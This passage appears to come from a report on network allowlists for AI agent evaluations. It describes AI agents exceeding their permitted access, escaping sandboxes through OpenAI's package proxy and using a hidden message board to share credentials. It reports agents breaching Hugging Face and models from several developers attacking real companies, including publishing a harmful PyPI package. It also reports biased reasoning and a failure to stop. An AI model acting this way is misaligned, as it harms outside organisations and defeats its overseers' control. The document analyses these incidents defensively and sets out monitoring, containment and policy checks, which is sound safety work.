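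Of the 2,051 strictest-condition trials with complete records, 500 had at least one refused network request, 283 a refused privilege request and 158 a refused file operation. Network refusals make up over 90% of the total because they recur, averaging 10.5 per affected trial. An estimated 62% of them were repeat requests to a destination the proxy had already refused. Package installers retry automatically, so a high count is not a sign that the agent was trying to escape.

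Agents usually looked for another route after a refusal. One statistics task needs the R package RStan, and in 31 of 36 trials the proxy refused the main sites of CRAN, R's public registry. The agents tried other mirrors until they found the package in Ubuntu's repository, which the list permits. The allowlist slowed these agents down, but they still computed correct results in nearly every trial. All 36 trials failed only because each agent had installed the package where the tests could not find it.

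These detours raise the cost of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna compiled CompCert, a C compiler, in about 84% of runs with or without restrictions, but the restrictions nearly tripled the median cost per run. Grok 4.5 had the largest increase, from $46.20 for one pass through all 89 tasks in the open condition to $123.49 in the strictest. The seven impossible tasks account for about $47 of that $77 increase, so checking beforehand which tasks are still possible can save a good deal of computation.

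Replaying the official solutions also predicts where scores will fall. On the 50 tasks whose solutions still worked, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be noise. On the 32 whose solutions broke, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An evaluator can run this check before paying for any agent runs.

### What is on the list

The allowlist combines 202 domains from Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the manual for Claude Code on the web, with three from OpenRouter, which the experiment used to reach its models. Each trial also allows the harness's own model endpoint, such as `chatgpt.com` for Codex, if it isn't already on the list. The table uses Anthropic's headings, with some of the smaller ones merged.

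| Kind | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language package managers | 78 | `pypi.org`, `registry.npmjs.org`, `proxy.golang.org` |
| Development tools | 29 | `conda.anaconda.org`, `nodejs.org` |
| Cloud platforms | 27 | `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` |
| Code hosts | 18 | `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `bitbucket.org` |
| Container registries | 13 | `registry-1.docker.io`, `ghcr.io` |
| Monitoring services | 11 | `*.sentry.io`, `*.datadoghq.com` |
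| Model providers | 9 | `api.anthropic.com`, `openrouter.ai` |
| Linux distributions | 9 | `archive.ubuntu.com`, `*.nixos.org` |
| Mirrors and web fonts | 6 | `*.sourceforge.net` |
| Data formats and tool protocols | 5 | `json-schema.org` |

Even the model-provider group includes Anthropic's documentation and a telemetry address as well as model APIs. Fifteen of the 205 entries are wildcards, so the list allows access to far more than 205 hosts. One of them, `*.amazonaws.com`, covers storage that Amazon rents to the public.

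The list is long but leaves out sites that ordinary tasks need. It covers Ubuntu's package servers but not Debian's, and it omits CRAN. The official solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks need the network. Together they use 30 domains, only 9 of which are on the list. Davidovich and colleagues chose not to add the other 21, to avoid fitting the policy to the benchmark.

The copied list also lacks the limits that Anthropic's own service places on GitHub traffic. In that service, a separate proxy restricts GitHub API requests and release downloads to repositories that the user has attached to the session, and it accepts pushes only to the current working branch. Even with the proxy, files from any public repository remain available through `raw.githubusercontent.com`.

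### What a long list lets through

Blocking a website doesn't keep out its content if a permitted host has a copy. Davidovich and colleagues found many such copies when they wrote their replacement solutions. They downloaded one model's weights from Amazon storage instead of Hugging Face and another's from GitHub. The R package for one task came from a GitHub mirror of CRAN, and protein structure data came from an archive on Amazon's servers. These were legitimate files, but a published answer could reach an agent in the same way. Counting refused requests would not reveal this, because the proxy would have allowed the download.

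*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes blocking five GitHub domains that the 205-domain list allows. Removing GitHub from the list would still leave two other code hosts and storage that several cloud companies rent out. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` gives access to anything its users have put there.

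The list is also a weak barrier to data leaving the sandbox. Code hosts and cloud storage accept uploads, and monitoring services receive data from other people's programs. Most require an account, but an outsider who steers the agent may be able to supply one, as in the Cowork flaw. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which makes uploads harder.

Models can answer from memory even when the proxy blocks the data they need. The task that needs a file from Hugging Face is to report the number of tokens in a dataset. In 13 trials of the strictest condition, agents passed by submitting the exact number, although the proxy had blocked the dataset. The test checks only whether the answer file contains the number. Davidovich and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the number in training, but could not establish this.

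An evaluator can shorten the list by keeping only the groups a task needs. Anthropic's *network requirements* describes another sandbox whose allowlist is grouped by purpose, and users can turn off every group except package management. A test that needs only Python packages could drop 197 of the 205 entries, and pip normally uses two of the remaining eight.

### Docker's presets

Docker's Balanced preset allows mostly the same kinds of services as the 205-domain list, including model APIs, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Docker warns that some of the preset's wildcards, such as `*.googleapis.com`, cover many services besides AI, and tells users to remove the entries they don't need.

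An update can change a preset's rules. Docker added Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage to Balanced in version 0.35.0, which gave sandboxes access to another large public store of files. An evaluator who reports only "Balanced" has therefore not fully described the network policy. Publishing the output of `sbx policy ls`, which prints the rules in force, would supply the missing detail.

The Locked Down preset starts with an empty allowlist. An evaluator who runs the harness inside the sandbox can add only the model API's address, or add PyPI's two download hosts as well. The list may also include addresses the evaluator did not add, because Docker's kits, which are ready-made configurations for particular agents, can add the addresses their agents need. According to Docker, these additions apply even under Locked Down, but a deny rule from any source overrides them.

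Under both Balanced and Locked Down, Docker blocks a request that matches no rule and asks the user to approve it. This suits everyday programming, but in an evaluation, approving a request partway through would give later trials more access than earlier ones. Evaluators should finalize the list of allowed domains before the first scored run and approve no requests after that.

### Rules for each program

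NVIDIA's OpenShell can limit a destination to particular programs. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the program appear in the same entry. In simplified form, such a policy might be:

```
allow  pip, uv   ->  pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org
allow  claude    ->  api.anthropic.com
deny   everything else
```

`uv` is another Python package installer, and `claude` is the Claude Code harness. This policy would stop a download tool such as curl from reaching PyPI and pip from reaching the model API.

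To prevent an agent from replacing an approved program with its own, OpenShell records each program's cryptographic fingerprint when it first observes the program, and refuses connections if the fingerprint later changes. The agent also never runs as administrator, and the system folders are read-only by default.

The rules are weaker for programs that run other code. pip is normally a script, so the operating system reports the Python interpreter as the program making the connection. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, written for an early version of OpenShell, lists the interpreter among the programs that may reach PyPI, so any Python script the agent writes has the same access. The same entry allows any type of request to `github.com`. A separate entry restricts git to cloning and fetching, but that restriction would not apply to a Python script.

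NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that a program can also qualify for network access because an approved program launched it. The harness launches the agent's commands, so approving the harness for the model API may give every command that access too. An evaluator can test for this by calling the API from an ordinary script in the sandbox.

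Per-program rules also don't restrict what an approved program downloads, so pip could still install a later release that contains the fix.

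## OpenAI, July 2026: a package service becomes a way out

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited flaws in their package service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and the agents installed packages through a server that OpenAI ran. This was far less network access than the 205 domains in "Permission Denied" would have given them.

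### The design before the incident

OpenAI's research platform started a separate container for each training or evaluation run. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wanted to give each agent a usable computer, with a command line, Python and a way to install packages, while controlling the network separately. The network rules depended on the task. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access and gave others limited access to web pages or packages.

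Packages came from internal servers such as Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy partly to make installation more reliable, and that copy had internet access so it could download packages. Some runs could also use WebCache, a service that retrieved web content under central rules.

Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let agents upload files as well as download packages. Sharing a credential also makes a server's logs less useful, because every run appears under the same name.

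The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that its products use to block hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

### Transitive access

On 9 July, an agent that had gained administrator rights on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, a package service that the controls allowed it to use. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" because agents could use the network only to install packages. This was accurate for the sandbox's own connections but left out Artifactory's connections.

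A graph makes the difference visible. Each arrow means that one machine may open a connection to another:

```
sandbox  --->  package proxy  --->  internet
```

The sandbox can connect directly only to the package proxy, but it can reach the internet through that proxy. The sandbox's allowlist covers only the direct connection.

While the proxy works as intended, the second arrow is of little use to an agent. The agent can request a package by name, but the proxy's settings determine which servers the proxy contacts, and it returns only packages. An agent that can make the proxy send other requests can use all the proxy's connections.

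| Package proxy | What the sandbox may connect to | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | The proxy | The proxy, and public packages through it |
| Compromised | The proxy | The proxy, the internet, and any internal systems the proxy can contact |
| Compromised, with a separate firewall that lets it contact only registries | The proxy | The proxy and the registries |
| Holding only preloaded packages, with no internet connection | The proxy | The proxy and its packages |
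| Removed | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle column is identical in the first four rows, so an evaluator who checks only the sandbox's rules cannot tell these cases apart. The evaluator also has to list the outgoing connections of every permitted service and of the services behind it.

Preloading helps only if the operator also cuts the proxy's internet connection. If the proxy can still download a missing package, the setup belongs in one of the first three rows of the table. Even without internet access, an attacker who compromises the proxy can use it to reach other internal machines. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they moved from Artifactory to a research cluster, where they gained administrator access.

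The same analysis applies to any service that a sandbox may contact, including a web cache, a DNS server or a relay to the model API. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload used WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face, with access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. In the October red-teaming described earlier, OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost all the remaining outside connections, which suggests that Artifactory was not unusually weak.

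OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in self-hosted Artifactory and has patched all nine. Other evaluators who use Artifactory need those patches, but patching does not remove the proxy's own connection to the internet.

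### How a shared service connects separate runs

OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, but they all used the same package service:

```
sandbox A  --->  package proxy  <---  sandbox B
```

Neither sandbox can open a connection to the other, but if A can store something on the proxy and B can read it, A can send B a message. This requires no security flaw. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a protein database file that its task required, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI says that the agents used credentials it had given them and did not exploit any vulnerability.

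Blocking uploads may not be enough to prevent this. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, agents wrote their messages in the names of folders instead of in files. A package proxy that stores copies also changes whenever someone downloads a package it doesn't already have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that realised they were not alone after seeing traces of other users' downloads.

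Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, used the new message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined it quickly. A few of the agents that found the board refused to take part.

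The connection made a single agent's discovery far more dangerous, because other agents could use it. In Anthropic's argument about rare events, described earlier, each run is separate, so an agent that finds a way out affects only its own run. At OpenAI, agents used the board to share ways of reaching the internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the web and posted them to the board too.

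Messages between runs also undermine the scores, because evaluators normally treat each run as a separate measurement of what one agent can do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things as a group that they probably could not have done alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. A flag obtained with such help is weak evidence of the submitting agent's own ability.

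Agents can use files left behind by earlier runs. On 19 July, after the earlier agents had been stopped, agents based on a different internal model found material those agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

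An evaluator can avoid this connection by giving each run its own read-only copy of the packages and deleting it afterwards. Shared hardware may still carry messages, as OpenAI's red-teaming later showed. Engadget reports that OpenAI now allows communication only between authorised agents and has added checks for attempts by other agents to collaborate.

### The detection record

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access through Artifactory and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

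| Date (2026) | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. | Training and testing continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
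| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 5–6 July | | OpenAI blocked the known flaw, removed the shared credential from new runs, limited the requests agents could make and rebuilt the service. |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day. | OpenAI did not notice. |
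| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. | OpenAI did not notice. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory. | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. |
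| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. |

Hugging Face therefore announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were involved until a week after the attack.

### Why the earlier signals did not stop the runs

Different groups at OpenAI saw different parts of the problem. The team that noticed the message board in May and the responders who traced the network scan in June both had evidence that agents were using Artifactory in unintended ways. The June responders identified it as a message board and a route to other systems. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes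 that it should have responded sooner to some of these signals.

Partly as a result, OpenAI treated the July outage as a break-in on one server. It repaired the server and restarted the tests, although the agents still had the same tasks and were just as prone to look for a way out. The rebuilt Artifactory kept its internet connection. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, which showed only that some routes were closed. Another attempt succeeded on 8 July, when agents used a different flaw. Cutting the server off from the internet would have closed all the routes through it at once, but Artifactory could then have supplied only the packages it already held.

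OpenAI already had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on the cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said it had monitored only the "highest risk workloads". That category included the main training runs of its most advanced models and the use of those models inside the company, because both combined strong models with tools and access to sensitive systems. A hacking test with the usual blocks removed arguably belonged in that category too. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is a basic part of monitoring them.

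OpenAI's alerts came from a network scan, an outage and unusual account use, all side effects of the agents' activity. None of them directly showed that a sandbox without internet access had reached an outside address. Comparing a record of Artifactory's outgoing connections with the addresses of the public registries could have revealed this. The operator would have to keep that record outside Artifactory, because the agents gained administrator control of the service and could have altered a record stored there.

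Even after the decisive alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to the research cluster.

### Why the agents looked for a way out

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

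A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, although ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might not be. The numbers also don't separate the effect of an unsolvable task from that of a long run. Agents work longer on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning, some of them far more than its products allow, were more likely to use the board. The two causes probably worked together, since an agent with an easy task has little use for the extra reasoning.

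In some training runs, the network policy made the task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive, but the agent's sandbox had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get the files through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had, but failed. The protein database file that prompted the first note on the message board was also inaccessible. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but it says that with so many training tasks, it is difficult to ensure that each can be solved as intended.

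Training then rewarded some agents for getting around such limits. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The rewards some earned this way made similar behavior more likely, as in Arctic-SWE's training on a leaked git history. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed and Artifactory provided a route to the internet. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances, but the increase in probing during training suggests that another combination could have had a similar result.

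Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's July statement had said that the models wanted test solutions, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's August account largely agrees, and adds that its scorer made no such check. The agents therefore gained nothing by continuing. Because they were not mainly seeking the answers, hiding those more carefully would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

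The agents' instructions may also have mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's products. This change is easy to make, but it depends on the model following the prompt, and the 1,200 agents on the board show how much damage a small fraction of runs can do. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt used in the original test. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents which systems were off limits.

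### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, denied all outbound network access from research sandboxes and cut off their access to Artifactory. It then removed Artifactory from the platform. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It later let workloads resume one at a time under new rules.

Some of the changes narrow what a sandbox can reach, and others are meant to limit the damage if an agent gets past the network rules.

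| Change | Relation to the allowlist |
|---|---|
| Removing the package service | Shortens it |
| Allowing cached internet access only where a task needs it | Shortens it |
| Two independent network layers | Enforces it twice, in case one layer fails |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Assumes that an agent may break out of its container |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Assumes that an agent may get past the network rules |
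| Faster shutdown | Assumes that an agent may get past the network rules |

Removing Artifactory, the package service, eliminates both the agents' route to the internet and the place where they left messages. It is the only change in the table that would have closed the July route regardless of which flaws the agents found. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. If a replacement has its own internet connection, sandboxes will again be able to reach a service connected to the internet, however secure its software.

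**Cached internet access.** OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access. They may use only a service that holds stored web content, and only if a task needs it. Other research can also use the service, and can have it fetch live pages, if OpenAI approves the individual case. Whether the service can fetch live pages matters more than its name, because a store that cannot fetch anything new is like the preloaded proxy in the table of reachable sets, while one that fetches live pages connects to the internet.

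OpenAI now applies one set of network rules at the sandbox and an independent set to the cluster around it. Using the same rules at both layers would not have helped in July, because the outbound controls had already blocked the agent's direct connection and both layers would have allowed traffic to Artifactory. The outer layer helps because it can also limit the traffic of shared services. If it lets a package proxy contact only the registries, an agent that takes over the proxy can't use it to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI has also added controls that stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules or opening new routes out.

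OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. A container shares the host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that gains control of it must still find a flaw in the software that separates it from the host. This protects the host and its neighbours, but it doesn't prevent misuse of a service that the virtual machine is allowed to contact, so an agent could have misused Artifactory even from a perfectly secure virtual machine.

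**Monitoring.** OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The first stage examines the model's internal activity as it produces each token. If anything looks suspicious, other models examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

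OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A new incident would be a harder test, because OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to improve its monitors for this kind of behavior. Better evidence came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a different fault. Business Today reports that the system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

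The agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing, which made their reasoning easy to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that such monitoring works less well if a model plans to cheat but leaves the plan out of its reasoning. Records of network traffic are useful partly because they don't depend on what the model writes.

In August, OpenAI was building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders would not have to find and stop each run. Control Room, described earlier, came out of this work in November. OpenAI also planned to stop an evaluation automatically if staff did not respond to an alert. These tools shorten the time between a decision and the end of the run, but the decision can still be wrong. On 27 June, responders could have asked for a halt but advised that it was unnecessary. OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which kinds of behavior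 staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

None of the measures in the table removes an agent's reason to look for a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It is using more automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

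An outside evaluator can't retrain the model but can change the test. Removing every unsolved task would eliminate much of the incentive to cheat, but also the tasks that would reveal a new level of ability. The evaluator could instead keep those tasks, limit how long an agent may work on each one, and let the agent report that it is stuck.

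## Irregular: sandboxes wrongly believed to be offline

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service to reach the internet. In separate incidents that became public from 30 July 2026 onwards, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used connections that someone had left open by mistake. These models were taking hacking tests run by Irregular, a startup that evaluates AI models for their developers before release. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, which is stricter than Anthropic's later API-only rule.

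### An open network and a real company's name

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's computers and retrieve a flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which the model helps a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company get data from a database the employee has no right to see. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real business used it, but they missed a little-known website with a matching domain. The prompt gave the target's addresses on Irregular's internal network, and nearly every run stayed on that network, but in a handful of runs a model went to the real website instead.

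EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular says it has fixed the problem, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company has given few details.

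In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular also insisted that this was not a "sandbox escape". A more secure virtual machine would therefore not have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic's incidents involved four different test scenarios in Irregular's environment, so the open network was not confined to one scenario. Irregular, however, traces the problem to a single scenario.

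### Anthropic's review

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents occurred in six of these runs, or about one run in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

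This search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered another set of runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. When a network policy may have failed, the list of tests that were supposed to be online may be wrong too, so searching every run for evidence of outside connections is safer.

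| Model | Effect on real systems | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (one run) | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information | No. It treated the system as part of the exercise until it ran out of tokens. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | No. It recognised that the company was real but continued. |
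| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful package on PyPI and entered a security company's database | No. It kept concluding that the internet was simulated until the session timed out. |
| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into one company's system after scanning about 9,000 targets | Yes, once it recognised that the company was real. |

In two of the incidents, the model had lost access to its intended target during the run. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the abort command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times.

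Confirming in advance that a task is solvable, as Anthropic advises, would not have caught either problem. An evaluator can also check throughout the run that the target still responds, and end the run if it doesn't. A working abort command helps too. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

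### OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models had received the same false assurance that there was no internet access. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. It also found credentials and used them on the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way when OpenAI published this account.

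In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August and identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to a Reuters report in the Shepparton News, an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". EconoTimes reports that Meta later found the model had changed a website's database during a test in early July.

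Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had known since the end of July but saw no need to disclose this publicly because the model had done no damage. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real.

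Sharing a tester exposed all four developers to the same fault. The earliest known incident happened six months before Anthropic's review, and a network check at any of the four companies could have alerted Irregular to the problem. Other evaluators have since checked their own records. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

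### Uploads to a package registry

In the Mythos 5 incident, a document in the simulated company contained instructions for staff to install a Python package that did not exist on the PyPI registry. Anyone with an account can publish on PyPI under an unused name, and the model published a harmful package under this one. PyPI's security systems removed it in just under an hour.

By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. The model had not targeted these companies and did not know that they existed.

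Besides downloading other people's code into the sandbox, an agent that can upload to PyPI can publish its own package, which may then be installed on computers unknown to the evaluator. Removing the package prevents new installations but does not undo earlier ones. An evaluator who allows access to PyPI should therefore allowlist only its two download hosts, which excludes uploads.

Anthropic does not know whether Irregular intended the task to be solved by publishing a package, but considers it plausible. If a task does require publishing a package, the evaluator can run a registry inside the test network, with uploads enabled and no connection to PyPI, and have the simulated company's computers install the package from there. The evaluator should also check that documents in the simulation do not mention package names that are still unclaimed on a public registry.

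### Operational failure or misaligned models

Anthropic's first report, on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think any system they could reach was part of the simulation. The models had also pursued only their assigned task, and the newest had stopped on its own.

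Anthropic revised this view over the next six weeks. In August it called the incidents a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, which it later called biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. In its September assessment, Anthropic said the July report had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

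The new evidence came mostly from replaying the transcripts with changes. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from its tools, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcript to add evidence that the internet was real, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. However, it went on acting outside the sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there.

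The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of good behavior than it first appeared. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but Anthropic can't tell how likely that was.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated access as permitted because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. In replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. That fell to about 23% when Anthropic added a notice to the site's output saying access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited access.

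Irregular argues that the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the website with the matching name was so poorly secured that most frontier models could have broken into it. The similar incidents at four developers support this view of the models' ability, but their willingness to cause harm varied much more. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for ordinary use, because the program running the exercise is designed to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that it was a simulation.

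Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It had left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy.

The operational and alignment explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But the experiments show that an evaluator can't count on a model to notice an open network and stop.

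### Whether a stricter policy would have prevented the incidents

An API-only policy would have prevented all the incidents if Irregular had enforced it on every machine in the test, because each incident required a connection to an outside system other than the model API. Enforcing it only on the agent's sandbox would have been much less effective, since in three of Anthropic's four incidents the traffic did not leave directly from the sandbox.

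| Incident | Route to the internet | Policy on the agent's sandbox only | API-only policy on every machine | API and read-only packages on every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Directly from the agent's container | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Mythos 5 | Through credentials found in the task | Probably not prevented | Prevented | Prevented, because the upload is blocked |
| Research model and Opus 4.6 | Through the target machines | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
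| OpenAI, Meta and Google | An open connection in the test environment | Uncertain | Prevented | Prevented |

The research model's case is another example of transitive access. The agent needed network access to its targets to attack them, and the targets could reach the internet. A hacking test therefore needs a network policy for the machines under attack as well as for the agent's sandbox.

Read-only package access would have prevented even the Mythos 5 incident. The model could have downloaded packages but not published one, and it could not have reached the email provider it used to register its PyPI account. This assumes that the evaluator permits only the registry's download hosts and that any package proxy is secure, which OpenAI's was not.

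A rule allowing the targets' whole address range would have been risky because it would have let the research model reach other companies' machines. After its own target disappeared, the model scanned the surrounding addresses and mistook those machines for part of the competition. Even a rule for a single address can become unsafe, because cloud companies often give a released address to another customer. Keeping the targets on a private network avoids both problems.

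### Checking the policy before a run

The intended policy already prohibited internet access, so no written policy alone could have ruled out these incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the fault sooner, and its API-only rule now includes a check before every evaluation.

Such a check has to start from every machine that the agent might control. For a test with the harness inside the sandbox and downloads from PyPI allowed, it could include these connections:

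| From | To | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's sandbox | Model API | Succeeds |
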